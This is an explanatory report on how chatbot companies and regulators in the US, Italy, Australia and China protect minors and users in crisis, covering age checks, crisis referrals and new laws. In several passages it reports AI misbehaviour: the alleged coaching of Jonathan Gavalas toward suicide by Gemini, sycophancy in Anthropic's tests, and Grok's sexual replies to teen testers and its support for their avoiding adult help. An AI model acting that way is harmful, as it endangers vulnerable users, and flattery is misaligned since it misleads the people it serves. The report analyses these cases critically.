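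Later releases seem to have brought little change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, describes the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. In November, the commentator thezvi noted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2's general safety scores had slipped somewhat. He was not very worried, because most scores remained high and he suspected that the model was often right and the grading rules wrong.

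Anthropic's December 2025 tests also examined whether Claude could recover after a conversation had gone wrong. The company took real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared with it, and had newer models continue them from partway through. The models treated the earlier replies as their own, which made it harder to change direction. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for Opus 4.1.

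The models did much worse in a similar test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of cases and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which users can find excessive, and had reduced that tendency in Opus. Most people may find a warmer chatbot pleasant, but it may be less likely to challenge someone who is losing touch with reality.

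### Minors can still use Claude in other companies' apps

Anthropic's age limit applies to its own app, but Anthropic (2026) lets other organisations offer products built on its models to minors if they add safeguards. Its guidelines of 16 March suggest measures including age verification and filters for harmful content. A 12-year-old who cannot open a Claude account might therefore talk to the same model through a homework app.

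A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that the maker of a homework app knows its users better than Anthropic does and can restrict Claude to schoolwork. But the app maker starts with a model that lacks the system prompt used in Anthropic's consumer app, and the long-conversation tests show how much that prompt matters. If the app maker's own instructions are weak, a child could get less protection than an adult using Anthropic's app. Anthropic encourages developers to apply comparable safeguards if their users may be in distress.

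### Gemini for teenagers and younger children

Google generally lets people use Gemini on their own once they are old enough to manage a Google Account. That age is 13 in most countries, but 14 in South Korea and Austria, 15 in Vietnam and the Czech Republic, and 16 in Bulgaria and Croatia. A 14-year-old in California can therefore have an account without a parent's involvement.

Google announced in spring 2025 that it would open Gemini to children under 13. The children need an account that a parent manages through Family Link, Google's parental-control system. *Google's Gemini AI will soon be accessible to kids under 13* (Tom's Guide) called this the most important condition. Parents can limit screen time, monitor use and turn Gemini off, according to *Gemini AI now accessible to kids via Family Link* (Digital Watch). Google presented the chatbot as an aid for homework and storytelling,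 and promised not to train its models on children's data.

Parents first consent to the child's Google account, when they receive a privacy notice about the information the company handles. According to Google's *Family Link Disclosure for Parents of Children under 13*, they can also decide whether the child can manage settings such as the record of their activity on the web and in apps. Gemini has its own setting in Family Link, which matters because a parent who set up the account years ago for a tablet may never have considered whether the child should talk to a chatbot.

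Google warns parents that its filters for minors are "not perfect" and that a child may see unsuitable material. Children under 13 cannot use Keep Activity, the setting that saves Gemini activity. Google does not offer Gemini to supervised accounts in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and some features have higher age requirements elsewhere.

In September 2025, Common Sense Media rated both the under-13 and the teenage versions of Gemini "high risk". Its testers found that the chatbot could still give minors unsafe information about sex, drugs and mental health. They objected that Google had added safety features to a product for adults instead of designing one for children, but credited Gemini with telling children it was a computer, not a friend. Google defended its safeguards for minors but conceded that some replies had not worked as intended, and said it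 had added protections.

Google began using age estimation in the United States in 2025 to find teenagers who claim to be adults. Its software can consider what people search for and which kinds of video they watch on YouTube, and an adult mistaken for a minor can correct the error with a selfie or an ID. This gives Google far more evidence than Anthropic, which mostly sees what a user tells Claude. A teenager might discuss only chemistry with a chatbot but watch videos that make her age obvious. The drawback is that Google uses records from unrelated services to decide what she may do.

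### The lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas's death

The main lawsuit over Gemini concerns an adult. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after his conversations with the chatbot. His father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, on 4 March 2026 on behalf of his son's estate, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. The lawsuit alleges wrongful death and product liability.

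Gavalas began using Gemini for help with writing and shopping. SiliconANGLE's *Google responds to lawsuit alleging Gemini coached a man to kill himself* (2026) reported that when Google introduced its voice assistant, Gemini Live, he told the chatbot it was "way too real". The complaint alleges that he came to see Gemini as his closest ally. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) describes two months of interactions that allegedly ended in a four-day descent into "violent missions and coached suicide".

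O'Brien (2026) reported the allegation that Gemini directed Gavalas to cause a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's main airport and leave no evidence or witnesses. According to *A new lawsuit claims Gemini assisted in suicide* (Jones, 2026), the complaint also accuses Google of designing the chatbot to increase engagement through emotional dependency. It says the company lacked appropriate safety measures even though Gavalas had shown signs of suicidal thoughts.

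Google responded that Gemini had told Gavalas it was AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. It also said AI models were not perfect. If the referrals happened as Google described, they show that a referral duty can achieve little, because a chatbot could give a hotline number, as California and New York require, and then return to the story that was putting the user in danger.

The two states' crisis laws do not cover delusions. If a man believes that a chatbot has sent him on a secret mission, the developer must refer him to a crisis service only once he also mentions harming himself. By then, the delusion may be so strong that he trusts the chatbot more than a stranger on a hotline.

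In April 2026, Google announced a redesigned crisis panel for Gemini that would let users call, text or chat with a hotline in one step and would stay available for the rest of the conversation. Claude's banner, by contrast, disappears for two hours. Google also described safeguards to keep Gemini from claiming to be human or acting as a companion to minors. These address emotional dependency, a central allegation in the Gavalas case, but Gavalas was 36. Restricting the safeguards to minors would leave out adults with the same vulnerability.

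### Grok's age rule and its companions

xAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and required teenagers to have a parent's permission. In July 2025, the company added companions to Grok, including Ani, an anime-style woman who flirts with users, and Rudi, a red panda. Users could develop a continuing relationship with Ani, who became more intimate as they talked. Companions of this kind fit the definitions in California and New York much more clearly than a homework assistant does.

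Musk responded that month to concerns about children by promising a separate child-friendly app called Baby Grok. xAI also offered Kids Mode, a setting that parents could turn on in Grok's mobile app. The company warned in its terms that some features could produce crude humour, violence or sexual situations. This approach left much of the responsibility to parents, who had to know that the setting existed and that their child used Grok.

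Common Sense Media tested Grok from November 2025 to January 2026 through its mobile app, its website and its account on the social network X. Testers used teenage accounts and tried text, voice and image generation. They concluded that Grok was among the worst chatbots they had assessed:

- Grok did not ask for proof of age and did not seem to use clues in conversations to identify teenagers.
- Parents could not turn on Kids Mode on the website or on X.
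- Even in Kids Mode, Grok produced sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas.
- The companions engaged in romantic and erotic role-play, and a version of Rudi meant for children's stories eventually gave sexually explicit replies.
- When testers were reluctant to talk to an adult about their mental health, Grok supported their reluctance.

These results describe Grok in January 2026, and because the testers were looking for failures, they cannot show how often ordinary teenagers encounter them. But the failures in Kids Mode are serious because that setting was for users whose parents had identified them as children. Better age prediction would not have helped these users, because the restricted version itself did not work.

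### The trade-off between known and hidden minors

Anthropic's rule is the simplest to state, and it means the company doesn't need to build a teen mode. If Anthropic closes an account as soon as it confirms that the user is a minor, it has little need for the reminders SB 243 requires every three hours or the law's special limits on sexual content. Anthropic also avoids the hard question of how a chatbot should talk to a 13-year-old about sex, drugs or a quarrel at home.

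However, Claude's ban on minors means that almost every minor who uses it has claimed to be an adult. These users have a reason to avoid mentioning their age, and they get adult settings with no parental supervision.

Google's approach gives a teenager less reason to lie about her age, because she can enter her real birth date and still get help with her homework. When she does, Google knows she is a minor and owes her the extra protections of SB 243, if Gemini is a companion chatbot under that law. For a child in Family Link, a parent has told Google the child's age. The duties therefore apply most clearly to a company that invites minors to identify themselves, and a company that bans minors but does a poor job of detecting them may owe them less.

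A ban protects minors better if the chatbot is dangerous for them even with good filters and the company can find most of the minors who get in anyway. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to judge whether it can find them. Admitting teenagers is better if the version they get is safe enough to justify inviting them. Common Sense Media doubted that Gemini was safe enough and concluded that Grok was not.

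## Italy, Australia and China: rules with other definitions of the protected user

California's SB 243 gives minors extra protection only if the company knows they are minors, while regulators in Italy, Australia and China expect companies to act before they know whether a user is a minor. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, partly because it did not check users' ages. Australia requires a chatbot company either to check ages or to block unsuitable material for everyone. China regulates emotional relationships with chatbots at any age, and adds duties towards minors and older people.

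### Italy blocks and fines Replika

Luka, a San Francisco company, launched Replika in 2017. Users talk to a customised avatar that can act as a friend or romantic partner, and Luka markets the app as a way to improve emotional wellbeing. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to suspend Replika in Italy because of specific risks to minors, according to Reuters' *Italy's data watchdog fines AI company Replika's developer $5.6 million* (2025).

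Luka had stated that Replika was not for minors, but until 2 February 2023 the app did not verify users' ages, either at registration or during use, according to datepersonale.md's *administrative fine of 5 million euros*. In its order, the Garante also expressed concern that a chatbot that tries to influence users' moods could harm emotionally fragile people of any age. An app that promises emotional wellbeing is likely to attract such people.

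On 10 April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It found that Luka lacked a legal basis for processing users' data, published a deficient privacy policy and did not build data protection into the product's design. Under a privacy law, a missing age check can be a violation even if the chatbot never gives a harmful reply, because a company that bars minors without checking ages will still collect their data.

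Luka added an age check after the block, but technical assessments found it still deficient in several ways. The decision therefore came with a compliance order, which the European Data Protection Board's *AI* lists alongside the fine. An age check doesn't protect emotionally fragile adults, since they pass it, and the regulators' accounts of the case describe no change Luka made for them.

According to *AI*, the Garante's press release on the fine, the authority had opened a new investigation into how the model behind Replika was trained, and a court challenge to the decision was pending.

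ChatGPT's age check also works differently in Italy, where adults who appeal may need to provide both a selfie and an ID. It is unclear whether the Replika case influenced this difference.

### Australia questions four companion services

On 16 October 2025 the Australian regulator eSafety sent legal notices requiring the companies behind Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi to explain how they had protected minors from July to September that year. The notices did not order any change to the products, and eSafety said its choice of these four companies did not reflect a view of how well they complied.

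None of the four had robust age checks. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that they relied on the age a user entered, app store ratings or both. Apple's age checks at the time worked only if a parent had turned on parental controls. Chai took no action even when it found users below its minimum age, while the other three banned or suspended such users.

The companies also did little for users in crisis. Character.AI directed people to support when it detected messages about self-harm, but Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not, and Chub AI did not look for such messages. Nomi had seven employees, none of whom worked only on safety. OpenAI has people review worrying conversations, which a company of Nomi's size would struggle to do.

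eSafety also surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17. It found that 8% had used an AI companion, or about 200,000 minors nationwide, and that 79% had used a companion or a general assistant. More than half of the users had asked for the kind of support people seek from a companion, such as advice on their feelings or health. The companion services in the report therefore account for only a small part of minors' emotional use of chatbots.

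### The content that triggers an age check

Most of Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes took effect on 9 March 2026. They cover pornography, high-impact violence and material relating to suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. A companion chatbot must either be unable to generate material unsuitable for minors or have appropriate age assurance. It must also provide crisis and mental health information. eSafety can seek civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million from a company that disobeys a direction to comply.

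A company can therefore avoid checking ages by making its chatbot suitable for 13-year-olds, but if it offers erotic role-play, it cannot rely on birth dates that users type in. If a 15-year-old claims to be 25, the company cannot use not knowing her age as an excuse, because it should have had a better check.

The four companies responded in different ways:

- Character.AI introduced an age check for Australian users in early 2026. eSafety dates the end of chat for Australian minors to the same period, although the company had announced a deadline of 25 November 2025.
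- Chai ended free access in Australia on 8 March 2026, the day before most of the codes took effect. Users can still download the app but need a paid subscription to chat.
- Nomi promised further age assurance and added a hidden instruction telling its characters to reject encouragement of self-harm.
- Chub AI blocked the whole country.

Chai's paywall will discourage some teenagers, but it does not establish anyone's age, because a 16-year-old with a bank card can still subscribe. Nomi had not yet fulfilled its promise when eSafety published its report.

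A developer can fully comply with a country's law by blocking access from that country, but this does not eliminate the risk to users there. The block also shuts out adults, and anyone can get around it with a VPN, software that makes a user appear to be in another country. Before the block, Chub AI told Australians who searched for restricted characters, "Please use a VPN."

eSafety presents Chub AI's withdrawal as a result of its dealings with the company, but dates the block to 1 October, fifteen days before it sent the notices. The notices alone therefore cannot explain the withdrawal. Chub AI may have been reacting to earlier contact with the regulator or to the approaching codes.

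Changes that help users in crisis are harder to find. Chai told eSafety that it was introducing a system to refuse and redirect messages about self-harm, and Nomi said it had improved its detection of such material. Neither change refers users to a hotline, and eSafety's list of improvements includes no such referral. The report also covers no general-purpose chatbots, so it cannot show whether the codes changed ChatGPT or Gemini. Australian minors use general assistants far more than companion chatbots.

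### What survived from China's draft

China's internet regulator published draft rules on "human-like interactive services" on 27 December 2025. It and four other government bodies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The government was worried about emotional dependence as well as harmful content. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026).

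The final rules apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating and offer "sustained emotional interaction". Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt only if they do not offer such interaction. As in California, coverage depends more on how a product interacts with its users than on how the company describes it.

The table compares the Cyberspace Administration of China's draft, *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), with the final text as translated by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

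| | Draft, December 2025 | Final rules, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual partners and relatives | No general ban for minors; no imitation of an older user's relatives | Ban for minors; no specific ban for older users |
| Guardian's consent | For emotional companionship with any minor | For other human-like services, only if the user is under 14 |
| Minor mode | Required | Required |
| Emergency contacts | Minors and older people name a guardian or contact when they register | Providers ask users of all ages for a guardian or contact |
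| A user who states an intention to attempt suicide | A person takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts the guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes with help and contacts the guardian or emergency contact |
| Older users | Alerts to an emergency contact if health, life or property is in danger | Guidance, prominent risk warnings and prompt answers to requests for help |
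| More than two hours of continuous use | A reminder to take a break | A reminder to watch the time, every two hours |

The final rules for minors are stricter about romance and looser about parental consent. A 15-year-old may not have a virtual boyfriend even if her parents approve, but she can talk to other characters without asking them. The minor mode must offer time limits and reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive risk alerts, see a summary of use, block characters and limit spending.

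Providers must also take "effective measures" to identify minors. The draft would have moved suspected minors into the minor mode, but the final text refers to users the provider has identified as minors. That narrower wording may let a provider do nothing about an account that only looks like a teenager's.

The regulator dropped the duty to hand a conversation to a person and gave no reason in the text, but staffing would have been a serious obstacle. Doubao, the most popular Chinese chatbot, had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026. If 0.15% of them showed explicit signs of suicidal planning, the share OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT's weekly users, that would be about half a million people.

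The remaining rules still go well beyond the American crisis laws. A Chinese provider must respond to extreme mood swings with calming content that encourages the user to seek help. If a user clearly shows an intention to attempt suicide, the provider must promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, and giving a hotline number is not enough. The same duty applies when a user is suffering a major financial loss, which could help an older person who describes a fraud while it is happening.

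ChatGPT alerts an adult user's friend only if the user has chosen to name one. China's approach reaches people who would never have set up such a feature, but it takes away their choice to keep a crisis private. The rules contain no exception for someone whose guardian or contact is causing the distress.

### Chinese companies remove their companions

The largest companies reacted before the deadline by closing features that let users design their own characters. Tencent's Yuanbao did so on 30 June 2026 (Just Security, *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*). Alibaba's Qwen began doing so on 10 July, and ByteDance's Doubao followed on 15 July (The Decoder, *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*). NetEase announced that it would close its whole companion app, Miaoshi, on 14 July (The Indian Express, *Why AI ‘girlfriends’, virtual companions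 may no longer be accessible in China*).

Adults also lost their AI companions, although the rules ban virtual partners only for minors. AP's *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after the loss. Some users tried to recreate their companions by uploading old chats to other apps.

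The companies probably went further than the rules required because it was unclear which adult relationships were acceptable. The rules forbid providers from catering to users so much that they become dependent, but do not specify when comfort becomes dependence. Removing the characters was simpler than judging millions of conversations, and it also meant that providers of general-purpose chatbots did not have to separate minors from adults before offering romance.

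Providers that break the rules mainly risk losing the service. The maximum fine, for violations that harm someone's life or health, is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is trivial for ByteDance. But regulators can suspend a service, and app stores must check its safety assessment before listing it. A provider needs the assessment when it launches a service or adds features, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

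ByteDance kept its separate companion app, Maoxiang, and directed Doubao's users there. The general assistants can still provide emotional support in ordinary conversation, according to Global Times' *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions*, so a lonely user can still confide in Doubao every day. The closures removed personas such as a named boyfriend or a dead grandmother, but they may not have ended the sustained emotional interaction that the rules address.

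### Age checks in Chinese companion apps

A Beijing Daily reporter tested five companion apps as the rules took effect and found that two had made identity checks compulsory (*AI陪伴”新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧*, 2026). EVE admitted only adults, and MoMood asked anyone who claimed to be 18 for a name, a national ID number and an emergency contact's phone number.

The other three, Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao, had minor modes but let the reporter start chatting without an identity check. Once a user was in a minor mode, the restrictions were severe:

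- Zhumengdao allowed 40 minutes a day, with a reminder to rest every 15 minutes, and limited spending to 200 yuan a month. It offered users aged 9 to 15 only a few characters, such as a farming simulator.
- Xingye asked for a guardian's name, ID number and phone number, and locked minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.
- Maoxiang still displayed an English teacher and a physics teacher, but the reporter could not open a conversation with either. Just Security counts four such characters as still available in this mode.

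These limits are much tighter than those in ChatGPT's teen mode. A user who had declared herself a minor found that her long-standing characters had disappeared and she could not change her recorded age. Others discussed using a parent's ID number, which worked because the apps did not compare the document with the user's face.

The reporter also told a Maoxiang character that she was 13. The app displayed a warning that the user might be a minor, but she could close it and carry on. The app had detected the statement, so the failure was in how ByteDance designed its response. ByteDance could argue that it had only suspected the user was a minor and had not identified her as one.

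Zhang Shule, an industry commentator, told the newspaper that providers could look for accounts used mainly after school and during holidays, then ask their owners to confirm their age. OpenAI uses this kind of age prediction. A company may need it even with a national ID system, because an adult's ID number doesn't prove that the adult is the one using the phone.

Some of the changes reached adults. Maoxiang and Zhumengdao introduced the two-hour reminder, and a 20-year-old student told Global Times that her app now showed her how long she had chatted each day. The article also quotes a ninth-grader who used an app's adult mode, which had no time limit, and could send more than 1,000 messages in one session.

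There is much less evidence of changes for users in crisis. MoMood asks for an emergency contact, but the newspaper did not test whether the app ever calls that person. Neither article describes a new feature for older people. The rules on crisis intervention and older users were in force by July, but MoMood's request for contact details is the only product change that can be documented for either.

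### Age, knowledge and emotional vulnerability

The laws in all three countries protect a 15-year-old who enters an adult's birth date better than SB 243 does, because they require companies to try to identify minors. In practice, her protection depends on the age check. Luka's was deficient, Chai uses a paywall, and the Chinese apps accept a parent's ID. The duty to identify minors at least gives regulators grounds to punish a company for a poor check.

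The three countries differ more in how they treat adults. Australia's age checks protect only minors, and its requirement to provide crisis information resembles the American duty to refer. Italy's regulator recognised that an adult could be emotionally fragile, but its documented remedy was an age check. In China, a provider that notices a user of any age becoming dependent must display a prominent reminder that the replies come from AI.

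Under China's rules, Google's duty to Jonathan Gavalas, the 36-year-old whose father is suing the company, could have begun when he grew attached to Gemini, before any mention of suicide. But Google says Gemini told him it was AI, so reminding users of this may achieve little once they believe in the relationship.

In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese law scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the new rules for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable. They propose also considering a user's mental state. This would cover a fragile 36-year-old whom an age-based rule leaves out, but providers would have to judge every user's mental health. The December draft had moved in that direction by requiring providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence. Under the final text, they need only recognise safety risks promptly and act when they find signs of dependence or crisis.

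## California and New York rewrite the definition of a protected minor

Under California's SB 243, a 15-year-old who entered an adult's birth date could lose the extra protections for minors because the company did not know her age. In September and October 2026, the governors of California and New York signed laws that make it much harder for companies to benefit from not knowing a user's age. California's SB 1119 requires companies to determine users' ages or treat everyone as a minor. New York's Article 48 keeps the phrase "actual knowledge" but forbids certain chatbot features unless the company has determined that the user is not a minor. Both laws apply from 1 January 2027, so companies built all their existing features under the older rules.

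### Adam's Law drops the word "knows"

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, AB 1064, because he feared it would amount to a total ban on minors' use of chatbots. Work on SB 1119 began after that veto, and the new law lets companies offer chatbots to minors but regulates how the chatbots interact with them.

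The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes SB 243's three duties towards users the operator "knows" are minors. The operator of a companion chatbot must now choose between two approaches:

- determine each user's age through the signal that California's AB 1043 requires phones and app stores to provide, with a fallback if that does not work;
- give every user the protections for minors.

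Under SB 243, a company had fewer duties if it did not know a user's age. Under the second approach, the operator may not loosen a user's default settings until it has actual knowledge that the user is an adult, so not knowing a user's age does not reduce its duties. Few companies are likely to choose this approach for a general-purpose chatbot, since it would limit every adult to two hours a day until the company knew their age.

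SB 1119 uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so the doubt about whether ChatGPT and Claude are covered remains.

### How the age signal works

AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, treats a developer that receives an age signal from a phone or app store as knowing the user's age range. This applies on every platform where the person uses the app, according to *Companion chatbots* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis of SB 1119. If the 15-year-old's father entered her true age on her phone, the company must therefore treat her as a minor even when she signs in on a laptop.

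A teenager who uses the chatbot only in a browser may never trigger an age signal. If an operator cannot determine a user's age from that signal, SB 1119 requires it to rely on an age determination under section 27001 of the state's Health and Safety Code, so it can't simply accept a birth date the user typed.

The signal protects privacy better than a selfie or passport because the chatbot company learns only an age bracket, but a whole household's protection may depend on what one person entered when setting up a phone. Business groups that opposed other parts of SB 1119 liked this one, telling the committee that using an existing system would spare companies the cost of building a second one.

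### Limits that only a parent can change

From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits minors must apply four default settings to their accounts:

- the chatbot does not use earlier conversations in later ones;
- push notifications are off;
- a single continuous session lasts no more than one hour;
- total chat time across the operator's companion chatbots is no more than two hours a day.

Under SB 1119, a parent with a linked account can adjust each setting and can block access completely for a child under 16. If no parent has linked an account, the strictest limits stay in place, so a teenager who wants more time has to involve a parent. With ChatGPT's parental controls in 2026, by contrast, a teenager could avoid quiet hours by refusing to link accounts.

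A parent can also remove the limits. The law does not specify how an operator should confirm that the linked adult is the teenager's parent, so a teenager might persuade an older friend to pose as one.

The memory rule has several exceptions. A chatbot may use information needed to keep the minor safe, identify the user or apply the user's preferences. Users aged 16 and 17 can return to stored conversations if the operator doesn't use them to build a lasting profile. The operator may turn memory on by default for this age group only if it has effective guardrails to keep its safety measures from weakening over time. These guardrails may include limits on long conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards became less reliable in such conversations.

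SB 1119 also expands the rules on what a chatbot may tell a minor. Apart from its protocol against suicide and self-harm content for all users, SB 243 restricted only sexually explicit content for known minors. SB 1119 requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a minor, claiming to be conscious, giving excessive praise or encouraging the minor to rely on it for emotional support. The measures must also aim to prevent it from discouraging breaks or presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. Because the law requires only reasonable measures, one bad reply does not prove that an operator violated it.

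Families can sue if a minor suffers actual harm from a violation of the rules on crisis response, safeguards, default settings, AI notices or harmful replies. According to National Law Review, financial harm must exceed $1,000 and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. SB 243 let an injured user claim at least $1,000 per violation, so families with small losses may find the new duties harder to enforce in court. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected minor for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

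Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must also assess the risks to minors and document what it did to reduce them. Independent audits start by 1 January 2029 and repeat every two years, but the public will see only a high-level summary. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, which probably includes most small companion services, among them those with the weakest safeguards in eSafety's Australian report.

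### Two options in an imminent crisis

If a minor expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must provide timely support within the service and a clear referral to a hotline or text line. When the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one more thing:

1. If a parent's account is linked, notify the parent as soon as practicable and tell the minor about it. The operator must not do so if the notification risks serious harm to the minor.
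2. Give the minor a streamlined way to reach 988 or an equivalent helpline directly, for example through the phone.

An operator can therefore comply without telling a parent, even one whose account is linked to the child's. A button that calls 988 meets the requirement for every minor, though it works only if the teenager presses it. The company needs no staff to decide whether a particular parent is safe to alert. Matthew and Maria Raine allege that OpenAI failed to warn parents of known dangers, but the law named after their son does not require every operator to alert a parent before a death or serious injury.

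The operator has stronger duties if it knows that a minor has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with the chatbot. It must notify a parent if practicable, keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, and not delete the account during that time. A bereaved family would then have better evidence than if it had to reconstruct what happened from a locked phone.

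Because of the exception for cases where notifying a parent could cause harm, a chatbot could connect a teenager who writes about abuse at home directly to a helpline instead of alerting a parent.

### California's six-month gap

SB 243's known-minor duties end when the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, because their deletion has no delayed date. The duty to determine age starts the same day, but the default limits, crisis options, content rules and advertising restrictions do not apply until 1 July.

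As written, the text could therefore let a company determine that a user is 15 and still not have to give her SB 243's special protections for minors, or most of the new protections, during the first six months of 2027.

The crisis protocol and the duty to correct a misleading impression that a chatbot is human still apply, because they cover users of every age. Companies must still warn that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors. Families can still bring negligence and product-liability claims.

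The section that lets an operator treat all users as minors will be in force in January, before the sections containing the full protections. Someone might still argue that an operator that makes this choice owes all users those protections from January, but the operator could avoid the argument by using the age signal instead.

Legislators probably did not intend the gap. They presented Adam's Law as building on SB 243, and none of its sponsors argued for fewer protections in the meantime. SB 300, also by Senator Steve Padilla, could cover part of the gap if it became law. According to the committee, it would restrict sexually explicit material when an operator has constructive knowledge that a user is a minor, meaning it should have known. The bill was pending in the Assembly in April 2026.

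The gap will probably change little at OpenAI or Google, which have little reason to remove their protections for half a year. But a small companion app that added a three-hour reminder only because of SB 243 could switch it off.

### New York covers almost any conversational AI

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, adding Article 48 to New York's General Business Law. Article 47, the 2025 law on companion chatbots, covers only chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship, remember earlier sessions and ask unprompted questions about feelings. Article 48 covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

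ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini easily fit that wording, regardless of how their makers advertise them. New York exempts tools offered solely for customer service, efficiency, research or technical assistance, provided they cannot respond on other topics. A homework app that will discuss a breakup if a student mentions one is therefore not exempt. New York also exempts systems that businesses use internally, but its article does not contain California's exceptions for video-game characters and smart speakers.

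The article lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators may not provide to minors. Some concern harmful material, such as replies that promote suicide, disordered eating or drug abuse, or that are sexually explicit. Others concern secrecy, isolation and putting engagement ahead of safety. The most unusual rules deal with ordinary conversation. The chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is a human or fictional person, is alive or has human emotions;
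- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure;
- present anything as its personal opinion, even if the user asks for one;
- flatter the user;
- ask questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what the user wrote;
- use health information or personal matters that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

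The remaining items are deceiving minors about the chatbot's non-sentient nature and any similar feature that the attorney general adds by regulation.

These rules seem to forbid almost all role-play with minors. A chatbot that answered a student's questions as Abraham Lincoln, for example, would be presenting itself as a human character. The article has no exception for education.

The rule on flattery became stricter as the bill progressed. The first version, introduced in the New York State Senate in January 2026, restricted flattery only when the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety. Legislators later removed that version's ban on chatbots calling themselves "I" and its provision letting injured users sue for punitive damages. The final version gives express enforcement power only to the attorney general, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

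### Why a false birth date stops working

In New York, a user is a "covered minor" if the operator has actual knowledge that the user is under 18. An operator may provide the listed features only if the user is not a covered minor and the operator has used a permissible method to determine this. A 15-year-old who claims to be 25 is not a covered minor if the operator believes her, but the operator still may not provide her those features unless it has used such a method to check her age.

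The law firm Fox Rothschild concludes that New York effectively pushes companies towards checking ages, despite its "actual knowledge" wording. A company must check a user's age before providing the listed features, but it can offer a version without them to anyone unchecked.

Until the attorney general's rules are in effect, the article sets interim standards. A company can accept a user's word that she is a minor, but not that she is an adult. Its age checks must reasonably guard against circumvention. The company must offer more than one method, including at least one that either doesn't rely on a government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It can use information collected for the check only for that purpose, and must delete it immediately after the attempt unless another law requires the company to keep it.

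The company may still be protected if the 15-year-old gets past a good age check. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), an article by the law firm Holland & Knight, suggests that a company could argue it is not liable if it used a compliant method and did not actually know the user's age. The actual-knowledge definition therefore still matters. For example, a boy who fooled a face scan with drawn-on stubble would get the adult version, and the company would have a defence unless his later messages revealed his age.

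The attorney general's rules will decide whether age prediction is good enough. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* explains that New York based its approach on Article 45, an earlier law on social media feeds that also relies on age assurance. A prediction based on months of use might qualify as a reasonable method, but a new account has very little data to base one on.

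### The start date and a possible amendment

The enacted text sets a start date of 1 January 2027, which Holland & Knight still gave on 20 November. Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* instead put the start six months after signing, close to the 180 days in the January draft. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions another report that gave 1 June.

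The later dates could reflect a mistake or a planned change. Bot Mutiny notes that the Senate's page lists an approval memo for the law. New York governors sometimes use such memos to record amendments that legislators have agreed to pass later. Companies have to prepare for January, but the date and some of the wording could still change.

### The 15-year-old and the adult in crisis

The table compares how the laws apply to a 15-year-old who enters an adult's birth date and to an adult who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, assuming each law covers the chatbot.

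| Law | 15-year-old who claims to be an adult | Adult who expresses suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force in 2026 | No extra protections unless the company learns her age in another way | A crisis referral, and a protocol against harmful replies |
| New York's Article 47, since November 2025 | The same AI reminders and crisis referral as an adult | Detection and a crisis referral |
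| California's SB 1119, from 2027 | Minors' protections from July if the age check works or the company protects everyone | The referral under SB 243 continues; direct access to a helpline only if the company gives everyone minors' protections |
| New York's Article 48, from January 2027 | No listed features until the company determines that she is an adult | No new referral; limits on harmful replies end once the company confirms the user's age |

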